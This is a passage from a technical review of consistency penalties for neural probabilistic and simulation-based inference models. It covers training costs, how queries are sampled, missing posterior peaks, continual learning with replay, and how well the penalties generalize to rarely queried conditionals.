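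The marginalization and martingale penalties also lack the guarantee that Mishra and colleagues proved, because neither is strictly proper by itself. Gögl and colleagues varied the martingale weight over several orders of magnitude on simulated tabular data. Larger weights kept reducing the martingale violations, often by factors of a thousand or more, but accuracy was highest at moderate weights of about 1 to 10. Choosing the weight that reduced violations the most would therefore have given too large a value.

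For the main experiments on tables and time series, the martingale and imputation weights were chosen from a grid of 72 pairs using a classifier's validation accuracy. This choice required labels, even for the networks trained without them. It also gave the penalized networks an advantage over the plain baseline, which had no weights to tune.

### Warm-up and slow targets

Researchers usually leave the penalty off until ordinary training has produced a reasonable approximation. Before then, draws from the network's posterior miss the relevant parameter values. Mishra and colleagues also found that training on the variance loss alone from the start led to exploding gradients.

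| Experiment | Penalty off | Full weight reached |
|---|---|---|
| Two peaks, known likelihood | First 5 of 35 passes | Immediately afterwards |
| Two peaks, learned likelihood | First 20 of 35 passes | Immediately afterwards |
| Gene activity, learned likelihood | First 10 of 70 passes | Immediately afterwards |
| Restoring blurred digits, learned likelihood | First 20 of 100 passes | Pass 40 |
| Martingale penalty, tables and time series | First 100 of 500 steps | Step 500 |

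In the two-peaked problem, Schmitt and colleagues waited longer to apply the penalty when the likelihood was learned, because the penalty then depends on two unreliable networks instead of one. In the last row, the penalty reaches its full weight only as training ends, so its average weight over the run is 40% of the stated value. This difference matters when comparing the stated value with weights from other experiments.

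Even after the warm-up, the martingale penalty's target changes with every update, because the same network produces both the early prediction and the later predictions that it should match. Gögl and colleagues tried computing the later predictions with a slowly updated copy of the network. After each step, the copy's weights move 3% of the way toward the main network's, so the copy needs about 23 steps to close half of any gap between them.

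A copy can also solve the bias problem. If the later predictions come entirely from the copy, the gradient flows only through u, and the extra term σ²/n doesn't depend on u. Even the single-sample loss then gives the right gradient on average, and training has no direct incentive to make the later predictions less variable. This requires copying the whole network. Gögl and colleagues copied only the prediction head in the prediction-space version, so the encoder remained shared.

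The copies made no consistent difference to accuracy. Among networks trained with class labels, adding a copy to the prediction-space penalty raised average accuracy on six of the twelve time-series and tabular datasets and lowered it on the other six. Adding one to the latent-space penalty gave the same split. Some effects were large. Accuracy rose from 0.824 to 0.905 on road traffic but fell from 0.419 to 0.375 on the simulated sequences that end early.

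### The cost of training

The penalties add no computation to later queries, but they can multiply the computation needed for training. For the blurred digits, Mishra and colleagues used batches of 32 labelled pairs for the ordinary loss. The variance loss used 16 unlabelled images with 32 draws each, which adds 512 density evaluations for each of the two networks at every update. The total computation was still modest. Their longest run took about 100 minutes on one graphics processor, and the air traffic model trained on a laptop without using its graphics cores. Schmitt and colleagues recommend their loss when training data are scarce, later answers must be fast, and training time is not a bottleneck.

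The martingale penalty requires running the imputer and making several extra passes through the encoder, one for the partial record and one for each completion. But Gögl and colleagues measured only small increases in running time and memory in most comparisons. Their tabular runs took a few seconds each, and networks that small often leave a graphics processor partly idle. The overhead could be larger for a model that already uses all of the hardware. Choosing the weights can take far more compute than the penalty itself, since a grid of 72 pairs requires 72 training runs.

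### Models that make densities expensive

The variance loss needs fast density evaluation, which normalizing flows provide, but many researchers now prefer flow-matching and diffusion models. *GenSBI* (2026) reports that on standard benchmarks, flow matching consistently produces posterior samples that are harder to distinguish from true ones than those produced by normalizing flows.

A flow-matching network outputs a velocity for every point and time. A sample starts as random noise and follows these velocities in many small steps, each requiring a forward pass. Computing the density at the end point also requires the rate at which neighbouring paths spread apart, because spreading lowers the density. That rate is a sum of derivatives over the dimensions. According to *Flow Matching for Fast Posterior Sampling in Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026), an exact density therefore takes one derivative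 calculation per dimension at every step.

For a 784-pixel image and 50 steps, computing one density takes 39,200 derivative calculations. With 32 draws, the variance loss would need about 1.25 million for each image, and training would have to compute gradients through all of them. *GenSBI* rules out these models for a similar task, in which a random-walk sampler evaluates a learned likelihood at every step. Mishra and colleagues list an efficient self-consistency loss for these models as an open problem.

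A common shortcut estimates the sum of derivatives from one random direction per step, which removes the factor of 784. But the estimate's random error enters the log density, and the variance loss penalizes it as if it were a real inconsistency. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, it adds 0.25 to the loss, half as much as doubling the posterior's variance did in the normal example. Two independent estimates for each draw would remove this bias, for the same reason as in the martingale penalty, but would double the computation.

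Recent work tries to reduce the computation needed to evaluate the density itself. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (2025) takes sampling methods that train a network to move along the path in a few large steps, and extends them to likelihoods. Its two-step model, which uses the fast likelihood to improve its samples, achieved a better FID on CIFAR-10 than a flow-matching model of the same size with 1,024 steps. *Conditional Mean Flows* (2026) develops densities that take few steps to evaluate, specifically for simulation-based inference, where the variance loss originated.

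Image quality tests a likelihood only indirectly, and a consistency penalty has stricter requirements. If the fast density is a separate learned output, it may not match the distribution of the model's samples. The variance loss could then correct the density while the samples stay wrong. The variance removes any error that is the same for every parameter value, but an error that varies between them would shift the optimum away from the true posterior.

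## Choosing which queries to penalize

A consistency penalty applies only to the queries sampled during training, and most problems have far more queries than can be sampled. The query distribution therefore determines which contradictions the network learns to avoid.

### Why training has to sample

The marginalization penalty of Liu and colleagues compares the two sides of M(earlier) × C(next given earlier) = M(earlier, next). To count the distinct equations for D variables with K values each, first choose the next variable (D ways) and its value (K ways). Each of the other D − 1 variables is then either unknown or fixed at one of its K values, so

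number of distinct equations = D × K × (1 + K)^(D−1).

The garden example has 12 possible queries. Ten yes-or-no variables have 393,660, which a computer could check one by one. A black-and-white image with 784 pixels has about 10³⁷⁷, which is too many to check.

Liu and colleagues give a larger count, K^D × D! × D × K, which comes to 32 for the garden and 74 billion for ten yes-or-no variables. Their formula counts every combination of a complete data point, a complete order and a position in that order. Many of these combinations lead to the same equation, because reordering the earlier variables or changing the values of variables that are still unknown doesn't affect it. The formula also counts the next variable's value twice, once as part of the data point and once in the final factor K.

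Training checks only a tiny fraction of the possible consistency equations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which gives about 10⁷⁴⁰⁷ distinct equations. If each of the 50,000 training images supplies one equation per pass, the 25 passes of the second training stage check 1.25 million. The penalty can work only if the network generalizes from these to the rest.

Drawing every distinct equation equally often would be a poor choice. For the black-and-white image, each of the other 783 pixels would be known with probability 2/3, so nearly every equation would have between 480 and 565 known pixels, and their random values would look like static. Liu and colleagues instead draw a random order and a random position in it, which makes every number of known pixels equally likely. They take the pixel values from a data point, whose source is a separate choice.

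### Real data, model samples or random inputs

On the checkerboard problem, Liu and colleagues tried real data, samples from the model, random inputs and mixtures of these, and all worked fairly well. For realistic data, they advise choosing inputs that match how the network will be used. Real data are enough if users will ask only about data of the same kind. If the marginal network will also generate images, they recommend mixing real data with the model's own samples, as they did for handwritten digits. They consider random inputs a bad choice when only a small fraction of possible images are realistic. The paper reports no scores for the alternatives to support this advice.

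If M is used to generate images, the penalty needs to be applied to M's own samples. Suppose that a pixel has 256 levels and that, given the pixels already known, one level has nearly all the probability. M is right about that level but gives each of the other 255 a hundredth of that level's probability instead of a millionth. Real images almost never contain those levels at that pixel, so the penalty on real images is close to zero. But M generates a pixel by dividing its output for each level by the total, here 1 + 2.55, and sampling from the result, so it picks the right level only 28% of the time. The other 72% of its samples would contain a wrong level, each with a residual of ln 10,000 = 9.2, and the penalty on them would correct the error.

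Model samples have the opposite weakness, because they rarely include real images that the model wrongly gives a low probability. A mixture of the two covers both kinds of error.

### Dropping redundant conditionals

Shih and colleagues chose subsets and orders more selectively. Their any-order model has no consistency penalty, but they also had to decide which of an enormous number of conditionals to train. For each data point, they draw a subset of variables from the marginal queries that users are expected to ask, then split off its variables in a fixed order, highest-numbered first. For a query about variables 1, 3 and 4, this trains p(x₄ given x₁, x₃), p(x₃ given x₁) and p(x₁). The model later answers the query with the same three conditionals, so training visits each conditional about as often as users will need it.

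The conditionals near the end of these chains come up very often, because every query that includes variable 1 ends with p(x₁). Shih and colleagues simulated a million draws for twelve variables. The context in which only the first variable is known appeared 76,381 times, compared with 14,803 when the method removed variables in random order. The entropy they report implies that the fixed chains spread training about as widely as a uniform choice among 85 contexts would, compared with about 310 for random removal.

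They suspected this was too narrow. There are only twelve contexts with one known variable, and training on them repeatedly teaches the network little about the thousands of other contexts. So they multiplied each context's probability by one plus its number of known variables, which broadened training to the equivalent of about 250 contexts.

The table gives the average log loss, in bits per character or pixel value (lower is better), for networks trained for the same number of passes.

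| | text8 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete items, ordinary any-order model | 1.48 | 2.86 | 3.60 |
| Complete items, Shih and colleagues | 1.40 | 2.81 | 3.58 |
| Marginal queries, ordinary any-order model | 1.12 | 1.84 | 2.10 |
| Marginal queries, Shih and colleagues | 1.09 | 1.81 | 2.08 |

On text8, a gain of 0.08 bits per character amounts to 20 bits over 250 characters, making a typical passage of that length about a million times more probable. Each result comes from a single training run. The comparison on text also favours the new method because its chains run from left to right, while the ordinary model has the harder task of predicting characters in a random order, but this explains only part of the gain. In a separate test of training contexts, fixed chains without reweighting by expected queries helped slightly, as did reweighting with random chains. Combining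 fixed chains and reweighting helped more, and adding extra weight on larger contexts gave the best result.

The method gives up some of the any-order ability. In the garden, if rain is variable 1 and the ground is variable 2, the chains use P(rain), P(wet) and P(wet given rain), but never P(rain given wet). The network can still compute that by division, as 0.3 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.54. But if its estimate of P(wet) were 0.25, the result would be 1.08. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that conditionals computed this way can exceed one.

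A direct query for P(rain given wet) always returns a valid probability, but training never uses a context that contains the highest-numbered variable. Liu and colleagues therefore say the method loses any-order generation. The loss is only partial, because each training pass predicts all the missing variables at once, including some that come before the known ones. Shih and colleagues' network filled gaps scattered throughout a passage with mostly sensible text, although "examine the chamber" became "examine the bladder".

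On tables of continuous measurements, networks trained on the same principle matched or beat the previous best neural model on marginal queries in all 15 comparisons. On conditional queries, they did better on three datasets and worse on two.

Dropping conditionals also affects a consistency penalty differently from the log loss. A second route to the same probability wastes capacity under the log loss, but the penalty works by comparing the routes. If Liu and colleagues kept only the equations on the fixed chains, ten yes-or-no variables would have 59,048 equations instead of 393,660, and M could satisfy them all and still violate the sum rule.

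### Parameter values and the missing peak

The variance loss for Bayes' rule compares log ratios at several parameter values for the same data. Mishra and colleagues name the prior and the network's current posterior as the two natural sources of these values. Like Schmitt and colleagues before them, they used the network's posterior in all their experiments, because they expected the largest deviations where the network's density is high.

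Draws from the prior are inefficient when the data are informative. Suppose the prior is N(0, 1) and 100 observations have narrowed the posterior to N(1, 0.01). Only about 10% of prior draws fall within two standard deviations of the posterior mean. With ten such parameters, about one draw in 14 billion is that close in all ten.

Drawing parameters from the prior distorts the variance loss. If the network returns N(1, 0.02), which has twice the correct variance, the loss is 0.5 for draws from the network and 3,750 for draws from the prior. Nearly all of the larger loss comes from parameter values that are very unlikely given the data. Schmitt and colleagues warn of this distortion when parameters are drawn from a distribution much wider than the true posterior.

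Evaluating the loss only at values drawn from the network can hide a missing peak. If the true distribution has two equal peaks and the network returns only one of them, the loss is zero (see the section on known likelihoods). A normalizing flow usually avoids this exact case because it gives every value some probability, but that probability can be so small that draws rarely land near the missing peak.

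Suppose the network has the right shape for both peaks but gives the second peak a weight of w instead of 0.5. If the peaks are well separated, the log ratio differs between them by ln((1 − w) / w), and the variance loss is w(1 − w) times the square of that difference.

| Weight of the second peak | Variance loss, network's draws | Variance loss, draws from the true posterior | Chance that ten network draws include the second peak | Ordinary loss above its minimum |
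|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 1.2 | 65% | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 5.3 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 12 | 1% | 2.8 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0002 | 48 | 0.001% | 6.2 |

As the second peak disappears, the network gets worse but its variance loss falls. Richter and colleagues showed that, when the draws are treated as fixed, the updates follow the gradient of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the network's answer to the true posterior. This divergence is smallest when both peaks have weight 0.5, so the updates do not actively remove the second peak. But ten draws from the same peak have identical ratios and produce no gradient. When the second peak has a weight of 0.001, 99% of the updates for this dataset contain no information about it.

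*A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (2024) analyses how a model loses a peak under this divergence when the target is a mixture of two Gaussians. It notes that the reverse divergence forces the model to cover both Gaussians, because the penalty becomes infinite if the model assigns zero probability to a region where the target has some. The ordinary simulation loss minimizes that reverse divergence, and the last column of the table reflects this.

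The anchor loss therefore guards against missing peaks, and Schmitt and colleagues used it in both two-peaked problems they tested. But it works only for data that resemble the simulations. For a real observation far from the simulations, the network's own draws may be the only check.

Adding a few draws from the prior is a possible compromise. Suppose the prior is N(0, 1), the peaks are N(−1.5, 0.04) and N(1.5, 0.04), and the network returns only the second. A prior draw has an 11% chance of landing within two standard deviations of the missing peak, so replacing one network draw in ten with a prior draw would produce a draw there about once in nine updates. But the log ratio at the missing peak is off by about 112, so that single draw would raise the variance above 1,000, and training would need some limit on the size of such updates. With many parameters, prior draws would almost never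 land near the peak.

For simulated data, a remedy that takes less computation is to include the parameter value that generated each dataset among the K values. That value is a draw from the true posterior, so over many datasets it would fall in each peak in the right proportion. This doesn't work for real observations, because their generating value is unknown.

Research on diffusion samplers gives reason to consider draws from sources other than the network itself. *Improved sampling via learned diffusions* notes that the log-variance loss allows draws from any source, so researchers can balance exploration against exploitation, for instance by training on paths that the sampler currently finds improbable. In *Transport meets Variational Inference* (2023), a sampler trained with a Kullback–Leibler loss missed many peaks of its target, while one trained with the log-variance loss missed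 none. However, that experiment compared two losses, not two sources of draws for the same loss, and used a single fixed target. For amortized posteriors, Schmitt and colleagues leave other sources of draws to future work.

### Unlabeled data that arrive in sequence

When real observations arrive over time and a network trains only on the newest ones, its query distribution changes with each dataset. In a study of continual learning, Mishra and colleagues measured how this affects the network's posteriors for earlier datasets. After training the network on simulations, they applied the variance loss alone to one dataset after another. After the last dataset, they compared the network's posteriors for all the datasets with reference posteriors from MCMC.

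| Model | Sequence of datasets | Result of training only on the newest data | Data stored for replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | One simulated, then nine public datasets, from house prices to superconductors | Severe forgetting | One of ten subsets from each dataset |
| Air passenger traffic | 15 countries | Substantial forgetting | Eight countries |
| Response times | One simulated, then eight experiments on attention | No marked forgetting | Five participants from each dataset |

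In the regression experiment, the network ended up less accurate than it was after training on simulations alone, so the later updates more than cancelled the benefit of training on real data. Separate copies of the network, each trained on one dataset, gave accurate posteriors for those datasets, which rules out the loss itself as the cause.

The response-time datasets were much more alike. Participants in all of them answered correctly 90% to 95% of the time and took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds on average. Mishra and colleagues suggest that forgetting depends on how much datasets differ from one another compared with the variation within each. Training a network on one of these experiments in effect trains it on the others.

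Replay prevented most of the forgetting. It adds stored observations from earlier datasets to each new batch and applies the same variance loss to the whole batch. It gave the most accurate posteriors in the regression experiment, and it was as accurate as a network trained for the individual country for most countries in the air traffic experiment. Because the stored observations need no labels, a small memory is enough. When memory ran out, the researchers grouped the stored observations by their estimated parameters and kept one from each group. For air traffic, accuracy was good with seven or more countries in memory and declined with six or fewer.

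For cases where privacy rules forbid storing old observations, the researchers tested elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the network weights that mattered most for earlier data. It reduced forgetting in both experiments where forgetting occurred, but in the regression experiment it was only marginally better than training on simulations alone. Adding it to replay helped little unless the replay memory held only two or three countries. Unlike replay, it is a regularizer, so it can pull the network away from the true posterior for the new data.

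The method's weak results may come from measuring each weight's importance by the squared gradient of the variance loss on earlier data. If the network has learned a posterior exactly, all the log ratios are equal and this gradient is zero. The method then assigns no importance to the weights that produce the correct answer, so it gives the least protection to the posteriors the network has learned most accurately.

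### Choosing queries by the size of the violation

None of these methods uses the residuals to choose queries. Liu and colleagues draw equations from distributions chosen in advance, and the variance loss uses the parameter values that the network samples. An adaptive method would find large violations and train on them. The same choice arises with physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation by penalizing violations at sampled points. Some of their training methods add points where the violation is largest.

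Suppose that 1% of the equations have a residual of 1 and the rest have a residual of 0.01. The rare equations then account for 99% of the average squared residual, but random sampling uses 99% of its computation on the others. If we instead compute the residuals of 100 random equations and train on the equation with the largest, we will train on a rare one 63% of the time. This screening needs only forward passes, which take less computation than full updates, but 100 forward passes still take far more than one full update.

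Selection also changes what training minimizes, because large violations get more weight than their frequency would give them. Dividing each selected term by its relative chance of selection restores the original average, and still reduces the noise in estimating it if the selection follows the size of the squared residuals. Without that correction, training puts more weight on reducing the worst violations, which may leave larger violations on more common queries.

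A search over all possible inputs would also tend to find violations that nobody cares about. Liu and colleagues warn that their marginal network is unreliable far from its training data and vulnerable to adversarial attacks, so large violations on images of static should be easy to find. Training the network to fix them would use capacity it needs for realistic images. The search would have to cover only plausible inputs, such as real data with some values changed.

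Selecting queries by noisy penalty estimates also biases training. For the coherent sepsis model in the previous section, single estimates of the martingale penalty ranged from −0.06 to 0.09, although the true residual was zero. Selecting the largest estimates would pick out patients whose sampled laboratory results were both abnormal, and training on them would push a correct prediction upwards. Drawing fresh samples for the update after the selection would remove this bias. The marginalization penalty doesn't have this problem because it computes each residual exactly.

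Adaptive selection also does not help when the candidates cover too narrow a range. When the network has lost a peak, all the parameter values it proposes have the same ratio, so ranking them by violation does not reveal the missing peak.

### Broad coverage or expected queries

With unlimited capacity and data, the network could satisfy every equation, and the query distribution would matter only if it left some queries out. A real network has to divide limited capacity among the equations. The results of Shih and colleagues support training mostly on expected queries, although their best version deliberately moved some training away from the most frequent contexts. The replay experiments also support variety over volume, because a few dissimilar datasets preserved most of the accuracy.

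How narrowly to concentrate the penalty depends on how well researchers can predict the queries. Shih and colleagues simulated a robot arm with nine controls, in which an operator's policy set four and the network filled in the other five, so the network needed few kinds of conditional probability. But someone exploring a scientific dataset may ask about any combination of variables, and the rare combinations may be the interesting ones.

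A mixture limits the damage of a wrong prediction. If 90% of the penalized queries come from the expected distribution and 10% from a broad one, then

average penalty = 0.9 × average over expected queries + 0.1 × average over broad queries.

When the penalty is a squared residual, neither term can be negative, so an average penalty of 0.001 guarantees an average of at most 0.0011 on the expected queries and 0.01 on the broad ones. Training only on the expected queries would give a slightly better guarantee for them but none for other queries.

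The same reasoning applies to any change in how often each query is used. If no query is more than c times as frequent in use as it was in training, the average squared residual in use is at most c times the training average. But c can be in the millions if a query was rare in training, and there is no bound if use includes a query that training could never draw.

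## How much incoherence remains on rarely queried conditionals

A low penalty at the end of training shows that the network's answers agree on queries sampled often during training. Rare queries contribute so little to the average that their residuals can be large while the penalty stays close to zero.

### What a small average allows

The bound for a mixture of expected and broad queries extends to any group of queries. Let ε² be the average squared log residual over the query distribution, and let δ be the probability that training draws a query from the group. Then

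average squared residual in the group ≤ ε²/δ.

Suppose ε² = 0.0001, so two calculations of the same probability typically differ by about 1%. The table shows how large the typical (root-mean-square) residual could be in groups of different sizes.

| Share of sampled queries | Largest typical residual | Factor between the two calculations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.014 | 1.01 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
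| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 22,000 |

A network can reach these limits. If it satisfied every other equation exactly and had a residual of 10 on the one-in-a-million group, its average squared residual would be 0.0001. This is the worst case, though. A network with evenly spread errors would have a residual of about 0.01 on the rare group too.

A test on random queries may not distinguish these two networks. A sample of 10,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none from the one-in-a-million group, and a sample of a million has a 37% chance. Researchers would need about three million queries for a 95% chance of drawing at least one.

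The training loss does not bound incoherence on queries that training never draws. Suppose three neighbours each have a sprinkler, and training only penalizes inconsistency among answers to queries about one or two sprinklers. The network gives each sprinkler a 0.5 chance of running, and for each pair it assigns probability 1 to exactly one of the two running. Each pair has a valid joint distribution, and the pairs agree about the single sprinklers, so every penalized equation holds exactly. But no joint distribution over all three sprinklers fits these probabilities, because at least two of the three must be in the same state.

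### Errors along a chain

The probability of a whole image or text depends on many conditionals, and their residuals add up. For the marginal network M and the conditional network C of Liu and colleagues, chaining the D equations from the empty input to a complete item gives

ln M(item) = ln M(empty input) + sum of the D log conditionals − sum of the D residuals.

If the typical residual is ε at every step, the size of the last sum depends on how the residuals are related:

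| Residuals along the chain | Typical total | Total for D = 784 and ε = 0.01 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, with an average of zero | ε√D | 0.28 nats | 1.3 |
| Average of zero, correlation ρ = 0.1 between steps | ε√(D + D(D − 1)ρ) | 2.5 nats | 12 |
| All equal | εD | 7.8 nats | 2,500 |

Even a weak correlation between the residuals at different steps makes their total about nine times as large as it would be if they were independent. Some correlation is likely because the same weights produce the answers at every step. On CIFAR-10, the consistency error averaged about 0.3 in log probability. If that figure describes a single equation, errors over an image's 3,072 values would add up to about 17 nats if they were independent and more than 900 nats if they were equal.

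A long chain is also more likely than a single query to include a rare equation. If one equation in a million has a residual of 10, about one 784-step chain in 1,300 will contain one. The probability of that whole image will be wrong by a factor of about 22,000, even if the other 783 steps are accurate.

### Generalizing from 32 observations

Whether a penalty on a tiny fraction of the equations improves the rest depends on how the network generalizes, which these bounds don't cover. The clearest tests use the variance loss for Bayes' rule with a known likelihood, because researchers can then compare the network with the correct posterior on data not used in training. In this setting, any error in the posterior also violates Bayes' rule.

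Mishra and colleagues trained a network on a ten-dimensional version of the normal example, with prior N(0, 1) and likelihood N(θ, 1) for each parameter. The ordinary loss used 1,024 simulated pairs. The variance loss used 32 unlabeled observations, whose coordinates were scattered around 3. They then tested the network on observations whose coordinates were all close to the same whole number, from 0 to 11. Simulated coordinates have a standard deviation of 1.41, so a value of 11 is almost eight standard deviations from their mean.

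The network trained without the variance loss failed from 2 onwards, where the variance of its posterior collapsed to zero. With the variance loss, the posteriors remained almost perfect far beyond the penalized observations. Even four unlabeled observations clearly improved the results. With 100 parameters instead of ten, the loss still helped a lot, but the posteriors were less accurate.

The location of the unlabeled data mattered more than their number. The loss worked well when the data were centred on 1, 2, 3 or 5. When they were centred on 0, like the simulations, it produced no comparable gain on distant data. Applying the loss to familiar observations evidently did little to improve the network's estimates for unfamiliar ones.

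Extrapolation is unusually easy in this problem. The true posterior for each parameter has mean x/2 and variance 1/2 for every observation x, so a network that is accurate near 0 and 3 only has to continue a straight line. The test observations also lie in the same direction as the penalized ones, because all ten coordinates increase together. A test at −11, or with some coordinates at 11 and others at −11, would show whether the improvement extends to other directions.

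The second test used the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of differential equations that describes how a nerve cell fires. The model had seven unknown parameters, and each dataset was a series of 200 voltage readings. Mishra and colleagues rescaled the parameters so that each followed N(0, 1) in the 32,768 simulations used for the ordinary loss. The variance loss used 1,024 unlabeled recordings, with parameters drawn from a wider distribution with the same centre. The parameters for the test recordings were centred on −2.

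All seven parameters are negative in about 85% of the test recordings, but in only about eight of the 1,024 unlabeled recordings to which the variance loss was applied. The loss nevertheless improved the results for almost all of 1,000 test recordings. Parameters drawn from the network's posterior reproduced the recording well when the network was trained with the loss, but produced clearly different voltages when it was trained without it.

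This is better evidence of generalization than the normal model's results, because the voltages depend on the parameters in a complicated way. However, the test measured how close the average predicted voltage was to the recording. A posterior that was much too narrow could still score well, so the test doesn't show that the probabilities were right.

### Countries left out of the penalty

The results on real data are less favourable. Mishra and colleagues modelled yearly changes in air passenger traffic from 15 European countries to the United States. For each country, the network estimated an intercept, the effects of three predictors, and log σ, the logarithm of the random noise's standard deviation. One of the effects, β, describes how much a change in traffic depends on the previous year's change.

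The researchers applied the variance loss to data from 4, 8 or all 15 countries, then compared the network's posteriors for all 15 with reference posteriors from MCMC. They used the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The table gives the mean distance over the countries, with the standard error.

| Parameter | No penalty | 4 countries penalized | 8 countries penalized | All 15 penalized |
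|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.086 ± 0.019 | 0.033 ± 0.009 | 0.035 ± 0.013 | 0.006 ± 0.001 |
| Effect of previous change, β | 0.161 ± 0.024 | 0.070 ± 0.026 | 0.054 ± 0.023 | 0.009 ± 0.002 |
| Effect of household debt | 0.154 ± 0.045 | 0.112 ± 0.037 | 0.068 ± 0.026 | 0.014 ± 0.003 |
| Effect of GDP per person | 0.119 ± 0.033 | 0.102 ± 0.033 | 0.064 ± 0.023 | 0.013 ± 0.002 |
| Noise, log σ | 0.304 ± 0.076 | 0.282 ± 0.076 | 0.170 ± 0.058 | 0.011 ± 0.002 |

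These averages include both penalized countries and countries the penalty never covered. We can estimate the second group's error by assuming that penalized countries always reach the accuracy in the last column. For log σ with eight countries penalized, the errors of all 15 add up to 15 × 0.170 = 2.55. The eight penalized countries would contribute 8 × 0.011 = 0.09, which leaves 2.46 for the other seven, an average of 0.35 each.

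| Parameter | No penalty, all 15 countries | Inferred error, 11 left-out countries | Inferred error, 7 left-out countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.086 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Effect of previous change, β | 0.161 | 0.092 | 0.105 |
| Effect of household debt | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.130 |
| Effect of GDP per person | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.122 |
| Noise, log σ | 0.304 | 0.381 | 0.352 |

By this inference, the penalty made the estimates of β for the left-out countries about 35% to 45% more accurate but had no detectable effect on their noise estimates. The apparent increase for log σ isn't meaningful, because the inferred values have standard errors of roughly 0.1. The left-out countries may also have been harder than average from the start. The reported standard errors call for some caution too, because 19 of the 20 are identical to those the same paper gives for a different measure, the error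 in the posterior mean.

The remaining error may be concentrated in a few countries. With eight countries penalized, Mishra and colleagues found that the network's intervals for β agreed closely with the reference in 14 of the 15 countries. An error of about 0.37 in the other country and 0.03 in each of the 14 would produce both the average and the standard error in the table. Someone who checked a random country would then usually find a good estimate.

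In a further experiment, the researchers increased the number of simulations for the ordinary loss from 1,024 to 40,960 and compared applying the variance loss to 32 simulated datasets with applying it to the real data from all 15 countries.

| | β | log σ |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.088 ± 0.020 | 0.227 ± 0.045 |
| Penalty on simulated data | 0.133 ± 0.024 | 0.459 ± 0.073 |
| Penalty on the 15 countries | 0.018 ± 0.002 | 0.016 ± 0.002 |

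Even when trained on forty times as many simulations, the network without a penalty had far larger errors than the one penalized on the real countries. Applying the penalty to simulated data was worse than using no penalty for four of the five parameters. This agrees with the normal model, where unlabeled data that resembled the simulations didn't help nearly as much. But the bottom row doesn't show how well the network would do on a sixteenth country, because training included all fifteen countries in the test.

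### Marginal likelihoods beyond the penalized data

Kucharský and colleagues measured generalization using marginal likelihood estimates, again with a known likelihood. In their normal model with 20 unknown means and 100 observations per dataset, they applied the variance loss to 32 datasets centred on 5. The estimates were almost perfect for new datasets centred on 5. They were also much better than without the loss for datasets centred on 8, although a small error remained.

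A small relative error in the log marginal likelihood can mean a large error in the marginal likelihood itself. Under this model, a dataset of 2,000 numbers centred on 8 has a log marginal likelihood of about −7,800. An error of 0.1% would be hard to see on a plot of such values, but it is about 8 nats, which changes the marginal likelihood by a factor of more than 2,000.

Errors of that size would be serious in a comparison of two statistical models. Kucharský and colleagues tested whether two groups of measurements had the same mean, and applied the penalty to datasets with one group shifted up by 3 and the other down by 3. When they doubled the shift to 6, the penalty still improved the estimated Bayes factors but couldn't remove their bias.

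Each estimated log marginal likelihood is too low, on average, by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the error in the log Bayes factor is the difference between two divergences. If the network's posterior is off by 3 nats for one model and 1 nat for the other, the Bayes factor is wrong by a factor of e², or about 7. Equal divergences would cause no bias, but there is no reason to expect them when the models fit the shifted data differently.

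The real datasets showed the same pattern as the air-traffic table. When Kucharský and colleagues penalized 8 of the 15 countries, the marginal likelihoods improved mainly for those eight. Estimates for the other seven also improved but were less accurate than those for the penalized countries. The same happened when they penalized 10 of the 17 people in the word-recognition study. This supports the inference about left-out countries, although the improvement in their marginal likelihoods was more noticeable than the inferred change in log σ. A marginal likelihood depends on all five parameters, so the two measures needn't improve by the same amount.

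All these results assume a known likelihood. When Mishra and colleagues used a learned likelihood in the normal model, the penalty reversed the direction of the bias in the posterior's standard deviation but did not eliminate it.

### Longer texts and unfamiliar molecules

Liu and colleagues tested how marginalization models handle inputs unlike their training data. They trained M on passages of 250 characters, tested it on passages of 300, and compared its log probabilities with those from the chained conditionals. The correlation was 0.944, almost the same as the 0.945 for passages of the original length. M took 0.006 seconds per batch, and the chain took 350 seconds.

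But the absolute errors were larger for the longer passages, while the variance of the errors stayed about the same, so most of the additional error was a shift common to all the passages. Such a shift leaves the correlation unchanged but can distort other answers. The probability of the last 50 characters given the first 250 is M's output for the whole passage divided by its output for the first 250 characters. If the shift were 5 nats larger for the whole passage than for the first 250 characters, this conditional would be about 150 times too high.

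The test on molecules was harder. Liu and colleagues trained a model on a broad collection of drug-like molecules, written as strings. They then made 1,000 pairs, each containing a tyrosine kinase inhibitor (a type of drug) and an organic photodiode (a light-sensitive material). The model had trained on neither group, but it should give the drug a higher probability because drugs resemble its training data more. They matched the pairs for string length and other properties so the model couldn't rely on simple cues.

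M gave the drug the higher probability in 74% of the pairs, compared with 79% for the chained conditionals. Guessing would give 50%. M and the chain agreed 90% of the time. If that figure refers to the pairs, the results break down as follows:

| | Chain correct | Chain wrong |
|---|---|---|
| M correct | 715 | 25 |
| M wrong | 75 | 185 |

M and the chain disagreed on 100 pairs, of which the chain got 75 right and M got 25 right. These disagreements are incoherence, because both networks are meant to describe the same distribution. M made 260 mistakes in total, and the chain made the same mistake in the other 185 cases, so better agreement between the two networks would not have corrected those.

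### Coherent but wrong answers

A consistency test can't detect the 185 shared mistakes, just as it can't detect the errors of two networks that learn both directions of Bayes' rule and agree on uninformative answers.

Rare conditionals are especially vulnerable to such errors because the anchor loss is also weak there. Suppose that a pipe in the garden bursts on one day in a thousand and always leaves the ground wet. A network that ignores the pipe might give these answers:

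| | Correct answer | Coherent but wrong | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(burst) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| P(wet) | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| P(wet given burst) | 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| P(burst given wet) | 0.0024 | 0.001 | 0.0024 |

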